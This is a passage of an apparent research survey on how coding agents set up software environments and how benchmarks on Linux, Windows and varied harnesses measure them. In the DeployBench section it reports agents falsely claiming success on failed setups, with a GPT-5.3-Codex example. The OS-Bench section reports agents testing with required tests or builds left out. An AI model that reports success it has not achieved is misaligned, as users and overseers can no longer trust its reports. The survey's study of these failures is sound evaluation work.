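SetupAgent avoids both problems with a date. It installs Python packages with uv, a package manager that can ignore everything released after a given day:

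`uv pip install -r req.txt --exclude-newer 2022-04-11`

With the date cutoff, uv would choose NumPy 1.22, in which `np.float` still works. SetupAgent sets the cutoff to the date of the bug report. The cutoff also applies to indirect dependencies, which requirements files often omit. It does not apply to system packages, so `apt-get install graphviz` still installs the version Ubuntu currently offers.

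Even with the cutoff, SetupAgent succeeded on only 28.6% of the applications and 21.6% of a broader set of 2,377 Python projects. When it could reuse commands from a commit of the same project it had already set up, it succeeded on 58.5% of further tasks from the applications and 71.5% from the broader set. Vergopoulos and colleagues inspected five failures by hand. In four, the installation instructions were at least two links away, and in three, the only documented way to test the project used Docker containers, which SetupAgent could not run.

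When old packages are unavailable or won't run on a modern system, the agent has to adapt the code. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to install SILT, a data-storage system from 2011, on Ubuntu 22.04. SILT depends on data types that a later version of Intel's TBB library removed. GPT-5.4-Mini replaced some names and file paths, could not get the program to compile, and accurately reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that recreated the missing types, changed eight other files and passed. Changing the code is a reasonable way to get an old experiment running, but in a bug-fixing benchmark it would alter the code the agent is supposed to repair.

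### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

EnvBench, released in March 2025, contains 329 Python repositories and 665 in Java or Kotlin. Eliseeva and colleagues first tried a simple fixed script for each group and removed every project the script could set up. A Python setup counts as successful if a static checker, which reads code without running it, can find every package the code imports. Java and Kotlin projects have to compile.

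The best agent, which used GPT-4o, set up 6.7% of the Python projects and 29.5% of the JVM projects. Its Python scripts finished without an error 94% of the time, so an error-free run was almost no evidence that the environment was complete.

The low Python score is partly due to the test itself. Two experienced developers wrote setup scripts for 30 of the repositories, and only 66.7% passed, compared with 10% for the best automated method on the same sample. Some projects imported obsolete packages, and others determined their imports at runtime, which a static checker cannot follow.

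SetupBench, which Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam published later in 2025, starts the agent in a Linux sandbox and uses a fixed command for each task to check whether the agent succeeded. Such a command can test whether software runs, which EnvBench's static check cannot.

*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren et al., 2026) uses 100 of EnvBench's Python repositories and grades the setups with AI agents. One agent, the "prosecutor", looks for evidence of a faulty setup by importing packages, trying commands from the README and running the tests. Another, the "judge", checks each complaint, and the setup passes if the judge upholds none.

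The setup system, also called SetupX, stores lessons from earlier projects and takes snapshots of the container so it can undo a bad installation. It passed on 92% of the repositories, or 82% without the stored lessons. Claude Code passed on 73% with the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus. Part of SetupX's lead may come from the grading, because SetupX uses a checker during setup that separates setup faults from defects in the project, as the judge does.

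Pan and colleagues chose 200 Python repositories from EnvBench and RATBench, giving priority to those that an agent could not set up within ten steps. Their system, Graph2Env, keeps a graph of the project's requirements, such as imports, packages, system libraries and databases, and labels each one as met or unmet. Links show which requirements depend on others, so the system can install them in a workable order. When a command fails, the agent corrects the graph and the installation script. Before finishing, it repeats the whole setup in a fresh container.

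In 81.0% of the repositories, Graph2Env produced an environment in which pytest could find the tests without an error. On average, 59.3% of each repository's known tests then passed. Claude Code, using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 71.5% and 50.3% on these two measures. When Pan and colleagues gave the initial graph and script to SWE-agent, a general coding agent, the share of environments in which pytest could find the tests rose from 50.0% to 62.0%.

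DeployBench has the strictest criterion. Each of its 51 tasks gives the agent a research paper, its code and a new cloud machine without the necessary software, and the agent may not use Docker. A hidden program then runs a shortened version of one of the paper's experiments and checks the output. The five models passed between 7.8% (GPT-5.4-Mini) and 51.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) of the tasks. Time limits of 10 to 60 minutes per task make the test harder than it would be for a researcher with several hours.

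In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own, and in 60 of those it reported success. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, installed AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models, and tested it on a toy model. The test passed, but the task required a setup that could run the paper's experiment, which needed the `huggingface_hub` package, and the agent had never installed it.

After a failed command, agents that eventually succeeded read logs or changed the command 53% of the time, compared with 36% in failed runs, where agents more often waited or repeated themselves.

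### What counts as a working environment

Suppose a hypothetical Python project has 100 tests, 20 of which need a database. An agent installs every package but never starts the database. All imports resolve and pytest finds all 100 tests, so the setup passes EnvBench's check and the first of Pan and colleagues' measures. But only 80 tests pass, so SetupAgent would reject the environment, and it would score 80% on their second measure.

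Among the tests that still failed in Graph2Env's successful environments, 55.6% ended in an error that usually meant a service such as a database was not running. Another 21.9% ended in an error that usually meant a setting was missing.

| Source | Tasks | Criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliseeva and colleagues | 329 Python and 665 JVM repositories | Imports resolve (Python) or the code compiles (JVM) | 6.7% and 29.5% |
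| Zhou and colleagues | 100 Python repositories from EnvBench | An AI judge upholds no complaint about the setup | 92% |
| Pan and colleagues | 200 Python repositories | pytest finds the tests; average share of tests that pass | 81.0%; 59.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 51 research projects | A shortened experiment gives the expected output | 7.8–51.0% |

To measure how much the criterion matters, Zhou and colleagues ran EnvBench's own setup agent on their 100 repositories. The static check passed 90% of the environments, but only 38% passed when the prosecutor and judge examined them. The 90% is also far above the 6.7% from 2025, although the earlier result came from an older model and more repositories.

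Even the ranking of systems can change between benchmarks. SetupX beat Claude Code by 19 percentage points in Zhou and colleagues' evaluation but lost to it by 19 points in Pan and colleagues', where pytest could find the tests in only 52.5% of SetupX's environments. Pan and colleagues prioritized harder repositories, used a different model, and rebuilt every environment from the system's saved instructions instead of examining the container the agent prepared.

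Claude Code's saved instructions failed to rebuild the environment for 22 of its 200 repositories, compared with one for Graph2Env. These failures matter to someone who wants to create thousands of identical containers, but they matter less to a developer who only needs her tests to run on her laptop.

The criterion for finding tests can be harder to meet than the one for passing them. Pan and colleagues also tested pipreqs, a program that lists packages by reading import statements, and it scored 10.0% for finding tests but 11.6% for passing them. A single test file with a missing package makes pytest report an error during its search, even if most of the other tests could run and pass.

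### RepoLaunch on 152 commits

A fairer comparison changes only the model or the setup system and keeps the projects and criterion the same. *RepoLaunch* includes one, with 152 tasks in eight languages from three benchmarks in the SWE-bench family. It uses three commits from each project, as far apart in time as possible, so a system that could only handle recent dependencies would do badly.

RepoLaunch divides the work among several agents. One reads the project's files and chooses a base image, which determines the operating system and usually the language version. Another uses a shell, web search and written advice for the language to install the dependencies, build the project and look for its tests. A checking agent then accepts the environment only if most tests pass, including those for the core functions. Human reviewers found two incomplete builds among 100 accepted environments.

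The last agent reduces the history to a short list of commands for rebuilding and testing the project, and writes a program that extracts each test's result. A benchmark needs these results to identify its fail-to-pass tests. The table shows how often SWE-agent and RepoLaunch built a project whose tests could run, and how often they also identified the right tests. Both figures are shares of all 152 tasks.

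| Model | SWE-agent, build | RepoLaunch, build | SWE-agent, build and right tests | RepoLaunch, build and right tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 78.9% | 31.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.6% | 84.9% | 49.3% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.6% | 90.8% | 52.6% | 83.6% |

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 5 built slightly more projects than RepoLaunch, a specialized system, did with GPT-5, a weaker model. But RepoLaunch finished 64.5% of the full tasks, compared with 52.6% for SWE-agent, so the stronger model could replace the specialized system only for building. These projects are well known, and the models may have seen their installation instructions in training, so an obscure company project could be harder.

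The researchers also ran RepoLaunch on thousands of other GitHub tasks and sorted the failed builds into nine categories. People labeled 100 failures, and a language model labeled the rest. The model's category shares differed from the human ones by up to 20%. The ranges below are for six language groups on Linux.

| Reason for the failed build | Share of failures | What might help |
|---|---|---|
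| A command ran out of time or memory | 11–61% | A larger machine or a longer limit |
| The agent could not work out how to run the tests | 7–33% | Better setup skills |
| The project's code was broken at that commit | 10–21% | Editing the code, which the task rules out |
| The agent could not build or compile the project | 0–22% | Better setup skills |
| The agent could not install a dependency | 3–20% | Better setup skills |
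| The agent chose the wrong base image | 2–13% | Correct information about the required version |
| The project had no complete set of tests | 4–10% | Another way to check the result |
| The project needed a database or Docker | 0–10% | Permission to run more than one container |
| The tests needed an API key (a password for an online service) | 0–5% | Access to the service |

Only four of these reasons clearly concern the agent's choices or skills: the wrong image, dependencies, compilation and running the tests. Together they account for 69% of the failures in Java but 21% in C and C++, where most of the failed builds hit the 30-minute limit or ran out of memory. A low build rate in C++ may therefore be due more to the test machines than to the agent.

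### Why training often leaves setup out

The GitTaskBench benchmark asks agents to complete tasks using repositories without a prepared environment. According to *RepoLaunch*, agents failed to build the environment in 65% of cases, before they could start on the task. "Cases" could mean all attempts or only the failed ones, so the share of all attempts that failed at setup could be much lower than 65%. Either way, a single score for setup and programming together can hide which of the two went wrong.

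The same problem affects training, and many developers solve it by preparing the environments in advance. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes AutoBuilder, which does this for the coding model KAT-Coder. One agent writes a script that installs the dependencies and runs the tests, and another runs the script in a sandbox. AutoBuilder accepts the environment if the test program finds more than 90% of the expected tests and those tests give the same results on repeated runs. Its success rate rose from 16.5% to 57.2% with prepared base environments, templates and a library of earlier successes. It has produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages.

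Before the agent starts, KwaiKAT installs the existing dependencies and applies any dependency or setting changes from the reference solution that are not part of the intended programming problem. The stated purpose is to keep the agent's attempts focused on reasoning about code.

Suppose an agent sets up a project 57% of the time, fixes the bug in half of the working environments, and never fixes it in a broken one. It fails 71.5% of its attempts, and 60% of those failures are due to setup. Since the reward does not separate setup from repair, training would push the model away from everything it did in those attempts, including any sound reasoning about the code. In practice the effect would be smaller, since agents can sometimes fix a bug without running the tests.

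The KwaiKAT team encountered such noise in early training runs, where about 16% of attempts contained at least one sandbox fault. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. After they repaired the sandbox, the rate of false feedback fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often. Although these faults came from the infrastructure rather than the agent, a failed installation would lower the reward in the same way.

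Preparing environments in advance also saves time and money. RepoLaunch costs about $1.70 in model use per project. Du and colleagues use groups of eight attempts at the same task in training. If each attempt had to install the project, the same work would be paid for eight times.

This gives the model less practice at setup, and that practice comes from a biased selection of projects. AutoBuilder fails on about 43% of the repositories it tries, and those never become training tasks. They probably include many with unusual build tools, missing instructions or external services, where a developer would most want help.

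Applying dependency changes in advance also means the agent doesn't have to make them itself. Suppose a fix uses a function that exists only in a newer version of a library. In training, the newer version is already installed, so the agent can call the function and pass. On a laptop, the agent also has to notice the old version, upgrade it and record the new requirement for everyone else on the project. If it omits the last step, the change may work on one machine and fail in CI. KwaiKAT does add missing or mismatched dependencies to some of its training data, so KAT-Coder gets some practice at recovering from them.

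How much this hurts agents in practice is uncertain. The rise from 62.5% to 81.6% on RepoLaunch's tasks shows that a general coding agent can get much better at setup when its model improves. It is unclear from this result whether Claude Sonnet 5 was trained on setup tasks or improved at them through general progress.

There are strong reasons to prepare environments for bug-fixing tasks, but developers could still train models on setup as a separate task with its own reward. AutoBuilder's automatic check that the expected tests are present and give consistent results would be a suitable test. A failed installation would then count against the installation commands and not against an unrelated bug fix. Wang and colleagues name two systems, HerAgent and DockSmith, that treat building an environment as something to learn. None of the benchmarks above compares the same model before and after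 such training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

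## Benchmarks on native Windows

Most of the setup results above come from Linux machines, so they show how agents cope with an unfamiliar project but not with an unfamiliar operating system. Two benchmarks from 2026 put agents on native Windows. SWE-bench-Live/Windows uses real Windows-related bugs, and OS-Bench asks agents to restore features that work only on Windows or only on Linux. Most models scored lower on the Windows tasks, but because the tasks and harnesses also differed, it's unclear how much of the drop Windows caused.

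### SWE-bench-Live/Windows

SWE-bench-Live is a version of SWE-bench that draws on recent GitHub issues. *RepoLaunch* describes how the benchmark's Windows tasks were chosen from 2025 issues that developers of popular projects had fixed. GPT-5 judged 507 of these issues to be specific to Windows. From a random sample of 400, the RepoLaunch system could build 258 projects in Windows containers, and for 206 of them it could also extract each test's result. Only 72 had a test that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. A language model then removed tasks whose description gave away the answer or left out something the tests required, leaving 50. The set has since grown to 65 tasks, drawn from 600 issues.

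Claude Code works on native Windows, but at the time neither it nor the open-source harnesses SWE-agent and OpenHands ran inside Windows containers, so none of them could run these tasks. The researchers therefore wrote Win-agent, a minimal harness with tools like SWE-agent's, except that it sends commands to PowerShell instead of bash. The table compares each model's results on the benchmark's Linux tasks, using SWE-agent, with its results on the Windows tasks, using Win-agent.

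| Model | Linux tasks | Windows tasks | 95% interval for the Windows score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 17–39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.8% | 21.7% | 13–34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 30.0% | 20–43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 20.0% | 12–32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9% | 16.7% | 9–28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.7% | 20.0% | 12–32% |

*RepoLaunch* states that every model did worse on Windows than on Linux, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on Windows. Its Linux scores with the other two harnesses, 27.8% and 28.4%, were also below 30.0%.

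The intervals assume 60 tasks, the only total below 100 that could produce all six percentages. That is fewer than 65, possibly because some tasks had stopped working. SWE-bench-Live's guide to running the benchmark, *SWE bench Live*, lets researchers leave out tasks whose reference fix no longer passes on their machine. If the total was 60, Claude's lead on Windows is about one task. The four older models' scores would also fit a total of 30, which would widen Claude's interval to 17–48%.

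The Linux score lies just outside the Windows interval for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It lies inside the interval for the other four models, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

To study why attempts failed, the researchers examined 100 failed sessions by hand to define the categories, then had GPT-5.2 classify all the failures. On both systems, agents often failed to find the right place to edit. On Windows, a larger share of failures occurred because agents couldn't run the project or reproduce the bug. Faulty fixes, such as those that broke a working feature, made up a smaller share.

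The researchers think the Windows tasks are harder to run and test but often need only simple code, such as a Windows path in place of a Unix one, and that this simplicity kept the drop in scores modest. This is plausible, but a type of failure can become a smaller share of the total without becoming less common. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts fail on Linux, 12 because the agent can't run the code and 48 for other reasons. If 15 more fail on Windows, all because the agent can't run the code, failures for other reasons fall from 80% to 64% of the total, although their number hasn't changed.

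### OS-Bench

Each task in Jin and colleagues' OS-Bench gives the agent a project that works on one operating system, the source, but lacks some of the code it needs on another, the target. Developers often do this kind of porting. The networking library libuv, for example, gained two functions for broadcast and multicast messages on Unix on January 21, 2012, and on Windows two days later. The two versions are almost identical, but each calls its own system's networking interface.

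Real commits often mix such work with unrelated changes, so Jin and colleagues created the gaps themselves:

1. They ran each project's tests on Linux and Windows and recorded which lines of code ran on each. This is differential coverage. If C_t is the set of lines that ran on the target and C_s the set that ran on the source, the candidates are C_t \ C_s, the lines that ran only on the target.
2. A language model discarded differences that had nothing to do with the operating system, such as code that one machine happened not to test. People checked the lines it kept.
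3. A language model replaced the remaining lines with natural-looking placeholders that don't announce themselves with an error. People checked these edits too.
4. The researchers reran the target tests and kept the task if at least one test that had passed no longer did.

They also deleted the git history so that an agent couldn't recover the missing code from it. The benchmark has 140 tasks from 111 projects in C, C++, C#, Go and Rust, of which 91 target Linux and 49 target Windows. The average task involves an estimated 271 lines of system-specific code across seven files.

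OS-Bench tests every patch in two stages. First, all the required tests must pass on the target system. Second, every test that passed on the source system in the complete project must still pass there. For example, if a function that returns a program's settings folder is missing its Windows branch, an agent could pass the Windows tests by returning the Windows folder on every system. The second stage would reject that patch because it breaks Linux.

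Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenHands had the best score toward Linux, passing both stages on 24 of 91 tasks (26.4%). GPT-5.6-Sol with Win-agent had the best score toward Windows, passing both on 10 of 49 (20.4%). With so few tasks, this gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Jin and colleagues compare each model's Windows score with its best result from three Linux harnesses, which favors Linux. Comparing against SWE-agent alone would be fairer because its tools are the closest to Win-agent's.

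| Model | Toward Linux, target tests | Toward Linux, both stages | Toward Windows, target tests | Toward Windows, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 18.7% | 26.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 44.0% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 22.0% | 11.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.8% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.2% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.6% | 20.9% | 8.2% | 4.1% |

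All six models did much worse toward Windows when scored on the target tests alone. When a patch had to pass on both systems, the gap narrowed for every model, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored slightly higher toward Windows. Claude Sonnet 5 solved no tasks toward Windows, even though a task counted as solved if either of its two runs succeeded.

The gap narrows because many patches toward Linux fail the second stage, which runs on Windows. GPT-5.6-Sol with Claude Code produced 50 patches that passed on Linux, but 28 of them had no validated pass on Windows. In the other direction, 3 of its 13 accepted patches had no validated pass on Linux.

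Some or all of those 28 patches may have failed without breaking anything on Windows. A test with no recorded result counts as a failure, and a single unreliable test can be enough to fail a patch. If a project has 1,000 tests and each fails at random once in 10,000 runs, a harmless patch will fail this stage 9.5% of the time. Rerunning the complete project on Windows several times would show how many of the 28 failures might be due to unreliable tests.

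The instructions may also have contributed. The agent had to migrate a project originally written for one system to the other, and its final goal was to pass all the tests on the target system. The instructions did not require it to keep the project working on the original system. Many developers would assume that requirement anyway, but "migrate" can also mean leaving the old system behind.

Tasks that involve file paths or text encoding failed often, but so did the rest. These are GPT-5.6-Sol's failure rates with Claude Code on Linux and Win-agent on Windows:

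| Tasks | Toward Linux, target tests | Toward Linux, both stages | Toward Windows, target tests | Toward Windows, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involving paths | 44.6% | 78.6% | 78.1% | 81.2% |
| Involving encoding | 57.6% | 81.8% | 81.2% | 93.8% |
| All tasks | 45.1% | 75.8% | 73.5% | 79.6% |

Path tasks were therefore about as hard as the average task. Encoding tasks look harder, but there are only 16 of them among the tasks toward Windows. Many tasks have several of these labels, so a task in the encoding row may have failed for a different reason.

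Jin and colleagues also examined 35 runs of GPT-5.6-Sol with Claude Code that had failed the Linux tests. In 19 of them, the agent's own testing left out tests or build settings that the benchmark required. In simdjson, a library for reading JSON data, the agent turned off a form of the build that the benchmark required, then ran 108 tests. In difftastic, a tool for comparing files, the test output listed a required test as "ignored". The researchers found no evidence that these omissions were deliberate.

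The agent left part of the missing code unrepaired in 18 of the 35 runs, some of which are also among those 19. In yek, it repaired a permission check but not the output path, so the program still ignored the folder if a user supplied both a folder and a filename. All 35 runs took place on Linux, so incomplete testing isn't specific to Windows.

### Working on Windows and writing code for it

According to SWE-bench-Live's dataset description, its Windows tasks test both knowledge of Windows-specific programming and the ability to use PowerShell. These are separate skills. To fix the comma bug in Mara's `parse_amount` on a Windows laptop, an agent has to find and run the tests there, but the fix is the same on every system. An agent editing a Windows-only function on a Linux server needs to know how Windows works but doesn't have to use PowerShell.

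| | The fix is the same on every system | The fix depends on the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works on Linux | Most SWE-bench tasks | OS-Bench toward Linux |
| Agent works on Windows | Neither benchmark | SWE-bench-Live/Windows and OS-Bench toward Windows |

The empty combination is the most relevant to someone who develops ordinary software on Windows. The closest evidence comes from building projects, which mostly involves using the machine. In *RepoLaunch*, the same system built 60.5% of 200 tasks on Windows and 78.9% of 152 on Linux, averaging 41 steps on Windows and 25 on Linux. When it started from a bare operating system without the language's usual tools, its success rate fell to 46.0% on Windows and 67.1% on Linux.

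These were different projects, though, and the Windows machines had 16 GB of memory, compared with 1 TB, so some Windows builds may have failed for lack of memory.

Neither benchmark is a good test of whether an agent checks its assumptions. In OS-Bench, Win-agent's prompt specifies Windows PowerShell and gives the project's location as `C:\testbed`. It also includes a warning against ending a command with `exit $LASTEXITCODE`, which would close the session. The project is already built, as in most training containers. A model that still types bash commands has either failed to use correct information or hasn't learned the PowerShell equivalent. The scores don't measure how often it would have guessed wrong without the description.

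OS-Bench's task template also gives the project's location as `/testbed` in both directions. This works on Windows when the current drive is C:, because PowerShell then treats `/testbed` and `C:\testbed` as the same folder. A Linux path can therefore happen to work on Windows, so an agent that uses one without an error may not know which system it is on.

### A comparison that would isolate Windows

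In SWE-bench-Live, the Linux tasks are general bugs and the Windows tasks are Windows-specific bugs, so the difference in scores could come from the bugs, the machine or both. In OS-Bench, 29 projects supply a task in each direction, but the missing code differs between the two tasks.

The mix of programming languages differs too. Go, which was hard for every model, makes up 37% of the OS-Bench tasks toward Windows but 22% of those toward Linux. GPT-5.6-Sol with Claude Code solved 24.2% of the tasks toward Linux. Weighting its success rate in each language on those tasks by the Windows mix would give 21.8%, close to the 20.4% it solved toward Windows.

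The harness can change a model's score by more than the gap between the best scores. On the same Linux tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 11.0% with SWE-agent and 23.1% with OpenHands. An unfamiliar or less polished Win-agent could therefore account for much of a model's lower score on Windows. Windows could also have a larger effect than the scores suggest, if the coding in the Windows tasks is easier and this offsets greater trouble with the machine.

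A better experiment would test each model on the same ordinary bugs on Linux and Windows. The bugs would come from projects that support both systems, and each reference fix would have to pass repeatedly on both. Package versions, memory, processors and step limits would be the same on both systems. The harness could be too, because Win-agent can run in Linux or Windows containers. The researchers would grade every patch on both systems, whichever one the agent had used.

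Three additions would help explain any drop:

- **A second set of tasks with system-specific bugs.** If scores fall only on these, the model lacks knowledge of Windows programming. If they also fall on ordinary bugs, it has trouble working on Windows.
- **Different shells.** PowerShell 7 also runs on Linux, and Git Bash runs on Windows. If a model does badly with PowerShell on both systems, the shell is the likely cause. If it does badly on Windows with either shell, the cause is more likely to be paths, files or programs.
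- **Runs with and without a description of the machine.** If the description removes most of the drop, the model mainly had false beliefs. If not, it may lack the skill or ignore what it reads.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) uses a similar design to study a different question. It tests three sets of tools on two kinds of task, keeping the harness, models and prompts the same.

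The experiment would need more tasks than either Windows set has. If an agent succeeds on only one of the two systems for 20% of the tasks, researchers would need about 155 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points in success rate. They would need about 625 to detect a difference of 5 points. Running each task several times would reduce the effect of chance on the results.

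Researchers could run a similar test on a commercial agent, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which projects have been able to run on Windows instead of Linux since February 2026. The agent's firewall isn't available on Windows, so researchers would need another way to give both machines the same network access.

To blame training in Linux containers for a drop, the researchers would also have to test the same model from before that training.

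### The missing macOS benchmark

*RepoLaunch* reports finding no public macOS or iOS image with a command line to test on, and attributes this mainly to Apple's policy, which has not permitted anyone to publish macOS or iOS development containers. Using a Mac doesn't solve the problem by itself, because Docker on a Mac normally runs Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine. An agent in such a container gets GNU `sed` instead of the version its user has.

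Android was much easier to add because its public development images are built on Linux. RepoLaunch set up 23 of 25 Android projects and 22 of 25 projects for embedded systems such as the Raspberry Pi.

*SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) tests whether agents can add features to a codebase of about 5 GB written in Swift and Objective-C, the main languages for iPhone apps. This requires writing code for an Apple device, which is a different skill from using a Mac's terminal.

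*Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026) studied the evidence agents leave when they use "skills", which are packages of instructions. It tested three command-line agents, including Codex, on six projects under seven conditions, for a total of 126 combinations. All the tests ran on Macs with Apple chips, so the results can't show what difference macOS made.

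Researchers can still run tests on macOS without containers, as Silva and colleagues did for 500 Python projects in their study of portability. An agent benchmark could use rented Macs and restore each one to a saved state between tasks. That is practical for a few hundred attempts but much harder for training, where a model may make eight attempts at each of thousands of tasks. For now, most evidence on agents on macOS comes from user reports and bug fixes, such as those for `sed -i` and the missing `timeout` command.

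## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

Claude Sonnet 5 solved twice as many of the same Linux tasks in OS-Bench with OpenHands as with SWE-agent. The harness is part of the model's environment, and changing it can change the tools and how their results look, even when the computer stays the same. Several experiments from 2026 ran the same model in different harnesses on the same tasks. Some open models lost more than half their score, but most newer ones changed by less than ten percentage points.

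### One edit written for two harnesses

Take the comma fix in `parse_amount`. The harness in *SWE-OPD* (2026), which describes a training method for coding agents, has a tool named `str_replace_editor` that replaces an exact piece of text in a file. OpenHands has a tool of the same name, according to *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026). With OpenHands' argument names, a model could write the edit like this (the line of code is invented):

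```
{"name": "str_replace_editor",
 "arguments": {"command": "str_replace",
   "path": "/testbed/billing/money.py",
   "old_str": "n = first_number(text)",
   "new_str": "n = first_number(text.replace(',', ''))"}}
```

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness that expects a different tool name and different arguments:

```
{"name": "edit_file",
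 "arguments": {"path": "billing/money.py",
   "old_text": "n = first_number(text)",
   "new_text": "n = first_number(text.replace(',', ''))"}}
```

Suppose a model sends the first version to the second harness. The parser, which turns the model's text into a tool call, can read the JSON, but the harness has no tool named `str_replace_editor`. If the model corrects the name but keeps `old_str`, the call still lacks the required `old_text`. Even a well-formed call can fail, because this harness blocks edits to files that the agent hasn't read or that are outside the project folder. On Mara's laptop, the folder restriction rules out any path starting with `/testbed`.

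When a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the harness can return an error, which uses up a step but lets the model try again, or it can end the attempt, in which case one wrong name fails the whole task. When Fan and colleagues removed every file and search tool and left only bash, their smallest model kept calling the missing tools. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its attempts ended because of such calls, and the average attempt fell from 71 turns to 15.

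Harnesses differ in other ways too:

| What changes | One harness | Another harness | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | Tool calls in JSON | Each argument between its own tags | The parser finds no call |
| Shell state | `cd` carries over to the next command | Every command starts in a fresh shell | The command runs in the wrong folder |
| Truncation | Cuts each result at 24,000 characters | Shortens older results as the history grows | The agent misses an error in the part it can't see |
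| Planning | A separate phase before any edit | None | The agent starts editing too early, or keeps planning |
| Stopping rule | The model calls a `finish` tool | The model prints a submission marker | The agent announces that it is done but submits nothing |

The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) measured how well ten models followed the call formats of five harnesses. GLM-4.7 got every call right for one harness and none for another. GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 14% to 84%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 100%. The Qwen team's model averaged 92.7%, slightly below DeepSeek-V3.2. A high score was to be expected, because the team wrote this test and used its own tests to guide training.

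A format failure can be specific to one harness. In the same report, GLM-4.7 scored zero on format in one harness but solved between 70.4% and 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified in three others. A developer who tried only the first harness would think the model useless as an agent.

### Six models on four harnesses

Claude Code is closely tied to Anthropic's models, which makes it hard to test other companies' models in it. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, solved this with a program that translates messages between the harness and the model, leaving the harness unmodified.

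They compared six open models on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task and at most 100 turns. Two were general models, and the other four were versions of those two fine-tuned on coding sessions. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the scores, show the difference between each model's scores with its best and worst harness, first in percentage points and then as a share of the best score.

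| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Gap in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% | 21.0 | 72% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% | 44.2 | 84% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% | 27.8 | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% | 35.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 (starting model) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% | 13.6 | 49% |
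| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% | 29.3 | 59% |

SWE-Lego and Nebius-SWE-Rebench were trained on sessions collected in OpenHands. Nebius-SWE-Rebench scored 49.7% in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode's parser could not read its tool calls. Most of its attempts there contained no usable action, so the score is almost no evidence of how well it fixes bugs.

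A context limit also made SERA and Nex-N1 fail in Claude Code at first. They had been trained with contexts of up to 32,768 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and Claude Code reserves 32,000 tokens for output alone. The table gives the scores after Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models' context.

Nex-N1 is the most surprising case, because its developers trained it on a wide variety of agent frameworks. *Nex-N1* (2025) describes training sessions from more than 200 automatically built frameworks, in seven tool-call formats, and reports that the model generalizes well to harnesses such as OpenHands and Claude Code. In the DCAS results, the model did score almost the same in those two, but it fell to 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. The version of mini-SWE-agent tested had no tool-call interface, so training on seven tool-call formats may not have helped much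 there. Nobody has compared Nex-N1 with a version trained on the same amount of data in one format, so we can't tell from its scores whether the variety helped.

The OpenHands scores in the table, except Qwen3-32B's, are published results that Thangarajah and colleagues did not reproduce. Developers tend to publish scores from settings that suit their model, which could inflate the drop from OpenHands to the other three harnesses. This can't explain all the differences between harnesses, because Nebius-SWE-Rebench also lost 25.6 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, and both scores are new measurements.

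### Did fine-tuning cause the gap?

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because every fine-tuned model has a larger gap in points than either starting model. But a model that solves 29% of tasks can lose at most 29 points. As a share of its best score, Qwen3-32B lost 72%, more than SERA or Nex-N1, both fine-tuned from it. SWE-Lego lost a larger share only because of the parser failure, and its largest loss would be 29% without OpenCode.

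The fine-tuned models also beat their starting models in 11 of the 12 comparisons outside OpenHands. The exception is again SWE-Lego in OpenCode. The size of the improvement varied by harness. Nebius-SWE-Rebench gained 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, which is consistent with specialization to OpenHands. But SWE-Lego gained 23.6 points in OpenHands and 29.6 in mini-SWE-agent, which has very different tools, and that result does not fit the idea that models simply memorize their training harness.

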